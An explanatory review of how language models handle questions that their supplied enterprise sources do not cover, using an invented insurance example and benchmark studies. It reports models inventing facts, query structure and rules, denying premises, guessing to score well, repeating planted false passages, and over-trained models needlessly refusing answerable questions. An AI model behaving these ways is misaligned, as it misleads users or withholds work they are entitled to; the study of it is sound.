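# When a language model's authoritative sources do not cover a question: refusing, improvising and abstention in enterprise question answering

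## What does it mean for a question to go beyond the authoritative sources?

Enterprise question answering is the use of a language model to answer questions from material that an organisation has approved for the purpose. An employee or a customer types a question, and the system replies from a policy manual, a contract archive or a sales database rather than from the open web. This material is called an authoritative source, and the questions that can be answered from it are its scope.

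A question goes beyond the authoritative source when answering it requires a fact, definition, relationship or rule that the source lacks. This missing piece is a gap. The language model also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and holds in its weights whatever sources it is given. This includes a great deal about insurance, tax law and accounting, and the model can still produce a fluent reply when the source has a gap. Improvisation means filling the gap with content or structure that the source does not supply. The alternative is abstention, in which the system withholds all or part of the answer and tells the user that the source does not support it.

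### The two routes

Some systems answer questions from documents. Software splits manuals, contracts and memos into short passages and indexes them. For each question, a search engine finds the best-matching passages and puts them in the model's prompt, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model then writes the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A plain search of this kind always ranks some passage first, so a question on a subject that no document mentions can still bring back the five or ten nearest passages, which may look relevant.

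In the other route, the model writes a query in a formal language, and a database runs it and returns the result. In the simplest version, text-to-SQL, the model turns the user's question directly into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, set this up with 13 tables from a standard data model for property and casualty insurance. Their prompt gave GPT-4 the table definitions (names of tables, columns and keys, but no rows of data), then an instruction to return only a query, then the question. Software ran whatever GPT-4 returned.

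They also built a version with an ontology, a formal statement of the kinds of things in a domain and the relationships allowed between them. Theirs contained policies, claims and agents, and links such as "has policy holder" and "sold by agent". They gave GPT-4 the ontology instead of the tables, and it wrote its query in SPARQL, a query language for data expressed as linked facts. The software then used a mapping from the ontology to the tables to translate the query into SQL.

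A semantic layer does a similar job with less logic. It is an approved description of business measures (such as revenue), the dimensions along which users may split them (such as region or month) and the joins between tables. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the semantic-layer vendor Cube, distinguish a runtime form from a context form in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026). In the runtime form, the layer is code. The model requests measures and dimensions from it, a compiler turns the request into SQL, and a request for a measure that does not exist produces an error. In the context form, the layer is a document in the prompt. Nothing forces the model to follow it or stops the model from answering a question the layer does not cover.

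### An invented example

Suppose an underwriter at an insurer asks the company's assistant, "What was the loss ratio of our broker-sold flood policies last quarter, and may we renew them?" The insurer, its data and its manual are invented for this example.

The assistant has two authoritative sources: a semantic layer over the policy and claims database, and the underwriting manual. The semantic layer defines "loss ratio" as incurred losses divided by earned premiums, and can split the figure by line of business, quarter and the agent who sold the policy. It also includes a directory of brokers but doesn't link them to policies. The manual has a table of the lines of business that staff may renew, with the conditions for each. The table includes fire, theft and motor but not flood, and no other page of the manual covers flood renewals.

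"Loss ratio" is the safe term because its definition is written down, although the insurance trade uses more than one. The *loss ratio* entry from IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, defines it as incurred losses (claims paid and reserved) divided by earned premiums. The benchmark by Sequeda and colleagues adds expense payments and expense reserves to the losses. If the flood policies earned $1,000,000 in premium, with $500,000 in losses and $60,000 in expenses, the first formula gives 50 percent and the second gives 56 percent. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *Loss Ratios and Health Coverages*, warns that comparing ratios built on different definitions may mislead.

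A model that searches the layer for a match to "broker-sold" will find the "sold by agent" dimension, but the two terms mean different things. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US insurance regulators, describes an agent as someone who sells policies on behalf of a company or independently, and a broker as someone who works on behalf of the customer. A loss ratio for agent-sold policies would therefore not answer the underwriter's question.

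### Kinds of gap

The example has two gaps. The source is missing a relationship, the link between brokers and policies, and an outside rule, the condition for renewing flood policies. Policy and claims data can't supply that rule, because it comes from a company decision or from the law. The source would also lack a fact if nobody had loaded December's flood claims, and a definition if the finance department had never settled what "loss ratio" means.

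A gap differs from an ambiguous question, and the clearest formal account of the difference comes from work on text-to-SQL. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, a benchmark of problem questions, start from a question q, a database D and a set K of supplementary evidence such as business definitions. They write f(q, D, K) for the set of queries that correctly answer q, counting two queries as different if some state of the database would make their results differ. Then:

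- if f(q, D, K) contains two or more queries, the question is ambiguous;
- if f(q, D, K) is empty, the question is unanswerable.

An answerable question corresponds to exactly one query. For a university database, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" has no defined cutoff. A request for the administrative staff of the engineering department is unanswerable because the database contains no staff records. The benchmark's categories of unanswerable question include missing entities or attributes, missing relationships and missing external knowledge. Missing external knowledge covers both outside rules and some definitions, such as how numerical grades convert to letters.

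Questions that use undefined terms are hard to classify by counting workable queries. If "loss ratio" is undefined, the question is ambiguous by this count, because the term has a few textbook formulas and each gives a workable query. An undefined in-house term such as "tier 3 exposure" has no candidate formula, so there is no workable query to count.

Conflicting sources also count as ambiguity. If one approved memo divides losses by earned premium and another by written premium, both resulting queries have support in K. Questions containing "my" or "our" are also ambiguous when the system does not know who is asking. This classification is mathematically sound but a little too broad in practice, because it groups cases that need different remedies. The system can resolve ordinary ambiguity by asking the user, since an underwriter can say which department is "mine" or how recent "recent"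 should be. But an underwriter who picks one of two contradictory memos has not settled which one the company stands by, so a conflict, like a gap, needs someone with authority over the source.

### Inventing a fact and inventing structure

Improvisation looks different on the two routes. With documents, the assistant typically invents a fact. For example, it might write that staff may renew flood policies whose loss ratio is below 60 percent. Many underwriting manuals could plausibly contain that rule, but the one the assistant is using does not, and a reader who doubts the rule can ask for the page.

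With a database, the model more often invents structure, such as a join between two tables, a column, a filter value, or a formula for "revenue". Sequeda and colleagues found that GPT-4's faulty SQL contained columns that did not exist, filter values that did not occur in the data, and joins that did not match the design of the database. The faulty SPARQL queries used real classes and properties but connected them incorrectly, for instance by going directly from A to C where the ontology requires a step through B.

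A query that uses a nonexistent column fails, but most other structural inventions run without an error and return a number computed from real records, which makes them hard to catch. Rumiantsau and Fokeev call this silent hallucination. In one of their cases, a retail database recorded stock levels as daily snapshots, and models without the semantic layer often added the snapshots together, which gave totals about a thousand times too high.

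Their experiment also gives some idea of how much of this comes from missing definitions. They put 99 retail questions to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, first with only the table definitions and then with a short added document of measures, conventions and default meanings. Accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5 percent to 67.7–68.7 percent. The gain may be on the high side, because the company sells semantic layers and an analyst who knew the dataset wrote the document. But only the document changed between the two conditions. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong with it, so missing definitions do not explain all the errors.

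When a model invents structure, it can end up making a false statement of fact. In the insurance tables that Sequeda and colleagues used, each person connected with a policy has a short text code for their role, and the tables in the prompt do not list the permitted codes. A model asked about flood policies sold by brokers last quarter could reasonably filter for "BROKER". If the company's code is "BRK", the query runs but returns no rows, and the assistant reports that brokers sold none.

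### When a missing record means "no"

An empty result can mean that there were no such policies or that nobody recorded them in a form the query could find. The ABISS definitions do not distinguish between these cases, because they depend on whether a correct query exists, not on whether the data is complete. Sullutrone and colleagues discarded candidate questions whose reference query returned no rows. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published 1978) had already defined two ways of interpreting what a database leaves out.

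Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the data is false. Reiter's example is an airline database: if no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that it does not. Under the open-world assumption, the same statement is unknown. The closed-world assumption is convenient because true negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, and no one could record them all. But Reiter stressed that it requires total knowledge of the domain. It can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the information that either Alder or Birch sold a certain policy. It does not follow that Alder sold it, or that Birch did, so the assumption makes both statements false, which contradicts the database. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up of plain facts and simple if-then rules.

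The answer to the underwriter's second question depends on how the assistant reads the renewal table, which lists fire, theft and motor. On a closed-world reading, staff may not renew flood policies, and the assistant should answer "no". On an open-world reading, the table permits renewals for those three lines but leaves flood undecided, and the assistant should answer "I cannot tell".

Neither assumption works for a whole company. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out that the open-world assumption never permits the answer "no", while the closed-world assumption gives it even when the system should take no position. The remedy is to declare completeness separately for each part of a source. The survey defines a source as complete for a given selection of facts if it returns exactly what an ideal source, containing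 every true statement in the domain, would return. If a line above the renewal table reads "This table lists every line of business that staff may renew", and flood is not listed, "no" is the right answer for flood. The manual then has no gap on this point, because the general rule covers everything absent from the table, including flood.

The same insurer can declare its renewal table complete while treating its broker records as possibly incomplete, which logicians call a local closed-world assumption. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, describes the problem of working out whether a query's answer is complete from the completeness of individual tables. A calculated figure can depend on several kinds of record. For example, a trustworthy loss ratio for broker-sold policies would need complete records of claims, premiums and who sold what. If a fifth of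 the broker sales are missing, the query still returns a percentage, with no indication that it is based on incomplete data.

If nobody declares whether a source is complete, the answer depends on the technology's default, and defaults differ. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) explains that users of ordinary relational databases assume a closed world, where anything not recorded is false, while OWL, the standard language for ontologies, assumes an open one, where it is unknown. Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, found the same conflict within ontology-based systems. Linked data is considered incomplete, but SPARQL, the language used to query it, usually treats it as complete. An assistant that relies on SPARQL can therefore get the answer "none" when the information is only missing from the data.

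A company also cannot assume that the model will apply a declaration correctly when given one. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) contains 320 small puzzles, each in three versions with the same facts and rules but different instructions for interpreting missing information. In one puzzle, a service has passed its unit tests and needs deployment approval before it may go live, but the record does not mention approval. The right answer is "unknown" in the open version and "false" in the closed one. In the local version, it depends on whether the prompt lists the relevant property as complete.

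Mistral Medium 3.5 got 95.6 percent of all items right, but only 57 percent of the local items where the prompt declared completeness, so that absence meant "false". Most of its errors there were answers of "unknown". DeepSeek V4 Flash also made the opposite mistake. In a variant with one complete and one partial source, it treated absence from the partial source as a "no" in about 30 percent of the relevant cases. Llama 4 Maverick solved nearly everything, so a language model can do the task. These are template puzzles in near-symbolic language, and the six models do not include the strongest ones of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular assistant. But they show that a model can score high overall and still fail to distinguish "false" from "unknown".

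### What can happen to a question

One question, or one part of a question, can end in five ways. The replies are again invented.

| Outcome | What the system does | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Gives an answer that the source supports | States the loss ratio for all flood policies when a user asks for that |
| Unsupported claim | Asserts something that the source does not support | Passes off the agent-sold figure as the broker-sold one |
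| Premise denial | Asserts that something does not exist because the available sources do not mention it | "Brokers sold no flood policies last quarter" |
| Correct abstention | Withholds what the source does not support, and explains this | "The data does not link policies to brokers, so I cannot calculate this" |
| Needless abstention | Withholds an answer that the source does support | Declines to give the ratio for all flood policies |

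Premise denial is strictly a kind of unsupported claim. It has its own row because it resembles caution, as the assistant adds no new detail and seems only to report what it found. Answering "unknown" when "false" is justified is needless abstention, and was Mistral Medium's most common error above.

An unsupported claim can still be true. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a model given a small table with one field marked as not supplied. The model was told that missing means unknown and that it could look the value up, but it gave a definite answer without looking. In one recorded case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the candidate should not count because it could not confirm the field as a "yes". Such an answer is correct for one possible value of the field and wrong for another, so a test that checks only correctness will sometimes reward the guess.

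An answer can also go beyond the sources without adding a new fact. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study that counted how often models improvise, gives examples of replies that drop a qualification in the source. In one example, the source material stated that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the model answered that the score needed is 6.5. An assistant that turns "staff may usually renew" into "yes" does the same.

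The underwriter asked two things at once, and a single reply can mix several of these outcomes. It might give the correct ratio and label it as covering all flood policies, abstain on the broker-sold share, and then make up a renewal rule. A grader has to separate these parts before judging the reply.

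## What do language models do when the supplied material runs out?

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* grades mixed replies by scoring each part of the question separately. The author wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Each question has six versions of a short set of reference notes. One version answers all three parts, and the other five leave one or two open. Across the 30 cases, the notes answer 50 parts and leave 40 open.

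The author designed the incomplete notes to invite unsupported conclusions. In one case, they state that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge, and that family members have the same right to public healthcare as the main applicant. They do not state what the surcharge buys, so they do not support the easy conclusion that paying it makes healthcare free for the whole family.

Two models answered every case five times: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The basic prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that its reference material followed. Haiku made an unsupported claim in 140 of 196 parts that the notes did not answer (about 71 percent), and Llama did so in 161 of 178 (about 90 percent). These figures exclude refusals on safety or policy grounds. Both models also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts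 that the notes did answer. Unsupported claims counted even if they were true or hedged.

The author then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question. The rates on open parts fell to 0 percent for Haiku and 6 percent for Llama. Llama also withheld answers to 7 percent of the parts that the notes covered, while Haiku withheld none.

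The high default rates therefore do not mean that the models were unable to keep to the notes. Nobody had told them to, and many users would welcome some added general knowledge. A company that wants answers only from its manual has to state that in the prompt.

### Answers that strengthen the material

Most of the errors that remained under the instruction were answers that were more definite than the notes. According to the notes, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "no". The notes required a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract, but a model told the user to get explicit consent. These errors are harder to catch than invented rules, because a reader who checks the page will find a passage that nearly matches.

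The measured rate of these errors depends on which model grades the answers, so it is unclear how common they are. With Haiku as the judge, added claims appeared in 2 percent of Haiku's own answers to supported parts and 8 percent of Llama's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, the rates for the same answers were 17 percent for Haiku and 19 percent for Llama. The author also labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22.

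Whether one model scored better than the other depended on the judge. Under the basic prompt, the Haiku judge scored Haiku as handling 54 percent of all parts correctly and Llama 44 percent. The Sonnet judge scored them at 30 and 32 percent, which is a tie. But the main finding held under both judges. By Sonnet's count, unsupported claims on open parts fell from 85 to 2 percent for Haiku and from 93 to 9 percent for Llama.

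This is a small pilot. One person wrote all the cases and did all the hand labelling, both judges come from Anthropic, and neither of the tested models is a leading one. The notes were short, and the model always received all of them, whereas an enterprise assistant depends on what a search engine finds.

### Real gaps from dated wiki pages

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models that had a search engine, on a much larger scale. They used the wiki for the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items and creatures. They saved 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and let the models search only those. For the unanswerable questions, they used 170 pages created after that date.

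Copper horse armor, for example, had no page until July 2025. The saved pages give the armor points for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a search for the copper kind finds plenty of relevant text but no answer. Something similar happens in a company when a new product or regulation arrives before anyone updates the manual.

A language model wrote 700 questions from the saved pages and 300 from the new ones. A second model checked that the saved pages answered the 700 but not the 300, and the researchers reviewed the 300 by hand. Each question starts with a short scene, such as a player jumping a horse over a fence, which tends to lead the search engine to familiar pages. When the researchers tested ten models without the scenes, correct abstention rose from 50.9 to 57.4 percent. A test without such scenes would therefore overstate how often a model abstains.

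Under the prompt, models could use both the retrieved passages and their own knowledge, and were to decline if neither contained the answer. Most companies would want a stricter rule. The correct abstention rate is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions on which the model replied that it did not have the answer. Replies that denied the question's premise did not count. Another model classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96 percent of a 70-reply sample.

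To check whether the models had learned about the new items in training, the researchers asked the 300 questions without retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8 percent. Its published knowledge cut-off of June 2024 is earlier than all of the new pages, so it must have guessed from how older items work. Since the other models scored no higher, there is no sign that any of them knew the new pages.

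The study included 27 models. The researchers ran 13 of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which makes 40 configurations. The averages were:

| Condition | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Denied the premise | Attempted an answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One retrieval of five passages | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
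| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. The share of answerable questions the models attempted also rose, from 90.6 to 97.3 percent, so they did not simply become more reluctant to answer. A likely reason for the improved abstention is that a model given a list of four kinds of horse armor can check whether a fifth is on it, whereas a model working from memory has no list to check.

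### Why searching again made things worse

In the third condition, the model judged whether the passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds of search. Correct abstention fell by ten points on average, with significant drops in 30 of the 40 configurations and significant rises in none. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

One question was about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game's developers added after the cut-off. The right answer was twelve varieties. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three. With one retrieval, it correctly answered that the context did not contain the information. After further searching, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, wrote that people sometimes call this a Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

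The extra searches may not be the only cause. In 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five, which brings in more near matches, lowered correct abstention from 56.8 to 51.7 percent, and repeated searching lowered it to 44.9 percent. The prompt for the repeated searches also asked the model whether the context was sufficient, but not whether it should answer at all.

Two common improvements to search had a similar effect. One rewrites the user's question into better search queries, and the other uses a second model to put the best passages first. With both, average correct abstention across 12 models fell from 54.7 to 49.8 percent. It fell in every model, although few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by about a point, so an engineer who tunes a search engine only on those questions would miss the drop in abstention.

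### Premise denial and the effect of thinking

When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was not a recognised item in the game and would therefore provide 0. It then gave the value for golden horse armor. The model had no page on copper horse armor and could not determine whether it had since been added to the game.

Premise denial is common enough to change which models look good. With one retrieval, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7 percent of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1 percent. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the two would be about equal, at 72.0 and 73.9 percent. For a company, the stricter count, which excludes premise denials, is the right one unless it has declared the source complete. The study's prompt did not warn that the game might contain newer items, and nobody has yet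 tested whether such a warning would reduce the denials.

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. Without retrieval, turning thinking on significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that can run with or without it, and raised it in none. The average loss was 14 points. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. Perhaps a model that reasons at length searches what it learned in training, finds no copper horse armor, and concludes that it does not exist. If denials count as abstentions, thinking makes no clear difference.

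With one retrieval, thinking lowered the average by only 0.9 points, but its effect varied widely between models. The six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points, with Qwen3 8B rising from 35.0 to 63.4 percent, while the other seven models lost an average of 11.6 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 87.7 to 73.7 percent, although it had declined too many questions without thinking. It attempted 78.7 percent of the answerable questions without thinking and 96.0 percent with it.

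Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had already found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some are about things nobody knows, some contain a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

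Two of the models tested were reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, trained from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, they abstained 24 percent less than the originals. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where such training is supposed to help. For these tests, the researchers deleted the opening facts of a problem and left only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on ordinary problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

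The results from Thakur and colleagues are the better guide for an assistant that reads documents. Thakur and colleagues tested newer models, always supplied passages in the relevant condition, and switched thinking on and off in the same model, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. A company therefore has to test the thinking setting on its own model, and neither study gives a reason to turn it off everywhere.

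### Bigger models, newer models and training to abstain

Waiting for a larger or newer model may not solve a company's problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no change in average abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Thakur and colleagues measured rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Correct abstention with one retrieval had a correlation of −0.24 with size across 20 open models and −0.16 with release month across all 27 models, and neither figure is statistically significant. Accuracy on answerable questions did rise with size, with a correlation of 0.60.

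With only 20 models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The result for release date also depends on the strict scoring. If premise denials count as abstentions, newer models do better (0.47), because newer families deny premises more often. The closed models were cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the study contains no direct evidence about the most expensive models.

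Individual models differed widely. With one retrieval, the rate of correct abstention ranged from 13.0 percent for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, abstained correctly on 83.3 percent of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable ones, so a company gains more by testing several models than by buying the largest.

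Developers can also train a model specifically to abstain. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models of this kind against the models they started from:

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% (before training: 35.7%) | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% (before training: 57.0%) | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% (before training, same prompt: 75.7%) | 73.1% |

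Trust-Align 3B became very good at declining to answer, but it stopped answering more than half of the questions it should have answered. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent. Much of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its special prompt, since the untrained model did fairly well with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted more of the answerable questions.

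Trust-Align 3B withheld an answer to 56 percent of the answerable questions. Its developers trained it to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer, while this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. This difference explains only a small part of the loss, because the search engine returned the passage behind the question for 91 percent of the answerable questions. Most of the abstentions were therefore needless even by the model's own rule.

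### Does a strict instruction solve the problem?

Different instructions are probably the main reason the pilot's near-zero rates seem to contradict the Minecraft study's average of 56.4 percent correct abstention. The pilot's instruction limited models to the notes, while the Minecraft prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Thakur and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt from another benchmark, RefusalBench, that allowed only the supplied text. With that prompt, nine configurations of six open models declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, which agrees with the pilot.

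They also declined 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones, compared with 5 to 19 percent under the looser prompt. Much of this was due to poor search, since each model received only one passage, and it was the passage behind the question in just 46 percent of the answerable cases. A model that declines because it never saw the right page is following its instructions, but the abstention is needless because the source contains the answer. The number of needless abstentions a strict instruction causes therefore depends heavily on how good the search is. The pilot could not measure this effect because its models always had the relevant notes.

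*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested for a different weakness, being misled by passages that contain a wrong answer. Setiawan gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions from two public datasets, with five passages for each question. In one version, the passages contained the answer. In another, they were the search engine's highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer. In a third, software had replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same type. For instance, a passage that had named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song now named Anne Archer and was otherwise unchanged. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the questions.

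The models had an explicit rule to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the answer was missing from the context, they answered at most 1 percent of the questions. When the context was misleading, they answered 41.6 percent on average, ranging from 13.6 to 74.3 percent depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63 percent repeated the error planted in the context and 3 percent were correct.

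Setiawan compared this rule with four other approaches:

| Approach | Questions answered with a misleading passage | Questions answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Explicit rule to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Rule plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

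Even the simple rule removed 378 answers that the models had given from good passages, and 46 percent of those were correct. Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught most of the planted errors but also removed a great many good answers. It is also a strange check for a company to use, since companies usually supply an authoritative source to avoid relying on the model's memory.

These figures limit the pilot's optimistic result less than they first seem to, because a model that repeats a planted error is following the instruction to answer from the supplied material, not improvising. That instruction protects against gaps in a source, but it cannot help a model recognise that a plausible page is wrong. A company that vouches for its manual does not usually want the model to overrule it. The remedy for a wrong or outdated page is to correct or remove it.

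More worryingly, about a third of the answers under the explicit rule gave neither the planted error nor the right answer. The same models almost never answered when no passage contained an answer, so a passage that seems to settle the question may make a model less careful in general. The Sulfur Cube reply is a natural example, because every supplied passage was true but the model applied one to the wrong creature. An insurance assistant could likewise apply a passage about agents to brokers.

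The 41.6 percent figure may not apply to current large models, because all three of Setiawan's models were small and he ran them in compressed form on a consumer graphics card. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026 on misleading passages.

### How often do leading models guess without sources?

The best recent figures for leading models come from a test that supplies no sources. Jackson, Keating and colleagues wrote its 6,000 factual questions for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and describe them in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and business, and the firm revised them in October 2026. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

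On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8 percent, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must be wrong on about 12 percent of all questions. Even the most accurate model therefore gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly 57 percent of the 21 percent of questions it does not get right.

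Guessing rates can change quickly between model versions. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 to 51 percent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The trend is therefore hard to judge from studies of models a year or two old.

These rates are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has documents. The Minecraft study tested the same models with and without retrieval, and the two results were often only weakly related. Without retrieval, Command A correctly abstained on 2.0 percent of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next on 8.7 percent. With one retrieval, Command A reached 69.7 percent and Qwen3-Next only 13.0 percent. A company that chose a model for its manual based only on how often it guesses without documents could easily pick the worse one.

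### Why do models guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a two-part explanation. The first part concerns early training, when a model learns from a large body of text. If nothing in that text lets the model tell a false statement from a true one, it will sometimes produce the false one, just as any system that sorts items into two classes makes errors when the classes look alike.

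The second part concerns benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of guessing right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8 percent on questions about items it had never encountered, entirely by guessing. An honest model that abstained on all of them would have scored zero. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing, widely used benchmarks are scored, and argue that adding more special tests for hallucination will not be enough. Penalizing wrong answers is one way to change the scoring.

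Some of the other evidence fits this account. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open family of models, through its stages of training and found that abstention fell at the stage where the model earns rewards for answers that software can check. They suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to respond with an answer even when the question has none.

The account explains less when the model has sources in its prompt. The first part is about facts that the model cannot tell from falsehoods, but a model given the manual has the easier task of reading it to check whether it contains the answer. The second part may well explain why models fill gaps by default, since a model that has learned to answer everything will go beyond its sources if nothing stops it. But in the pilot, a single sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated this habit, so training had not made the models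 incapable of abstaining.

Incentives also cannot explain why abstention in the Minecraft study rose from 17.1 to 56.4 percent and then fell to 46.4 percent. The models and their training were the same in all three conditions, and only the prompts and the retrieved text changed. Nor do incentives explain why models repeat Setiawan's planted errors. A model that repeats "Anne Archer" from a passage is copying a clear answer, not guessing under uncertainty. Better scoring during training might make models abstain more readily by default, but they would still repeat outdated information from a retrieved page.

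## How can a system tell that retrieved documents do not contain the answer?

The easiest way to look for a gap is to check the search engine's scores. Many document assistants use an embedding model, which turns the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The search engine ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the question's. Abstaining whenever the best match is poor seems a natural rule.

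The insurer's manual shows why this fails. Suppose it also has a page on handling flood claims. If the underwriter asks "May we renew our flood policies?", that page matches well because it is about flood policies, and so does the renewal table because it is about renewals, but neither contains the rule for flood renewals. A question about fire renewals, which the table does answer, could easily get the same scores.

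*The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) notes that RAG toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex filter passages by a fixed similarity threshold. It measures how well the top similarity score separates successful searches from failed ones, using the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On questions that need some reasoning, the top score reached only 0.583, while a measure based on differences between scores reached 0.724.

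*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found no usable score threshold either. About a fifth of the retrieved passages were relevant. Tightening the threshold raised that share to only 41 percent and removed most of the relevant passages. In a 300-question test of an earlier version, the score was no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer or make it worse.

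A similarity check can still look excellent in testing if the unanswerable questions are on unrelated subjects. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows this with a very simple measure, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, this measure separated answerable questions from questions on unrelated subjects almost perfectly (0.993), but it scored only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. The flood renewal question is of this harder kind.

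### Five kinds of detector

Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on six datasets, using pairs that each contain two versions of a question with its passages. Only one version has passages that support an answer. For example, to work out when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, a reader needs one passage that names the director and another that gives the year of birth. The insufficient version might omit the second passage, replace it with one about the film's award, or change the question to where the director was born. A detector's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the sufficient version higher, with ties counting as half.

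| Detector | Input | Output | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | Question and passages | How well the passages match the question | 0.721 |
| Stated confidence | Question, passages and a draft answer | The model's probability that the draft is right | 0.635 |
| Agreement among samples | Several draft answers | How much they differ in meaning | 0.562 |
| Sufficiency judge | Question and passages | "Sufficient" or "insufficient" | 0.784 with GPT-6 Luna, 0.540 with a small model |
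| Claim check | Passages and a finished answer | Whether the passages support the answer | 0.647 |

Every detector in the table except GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, ran on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Those detectors might also score higher with a stronger model.

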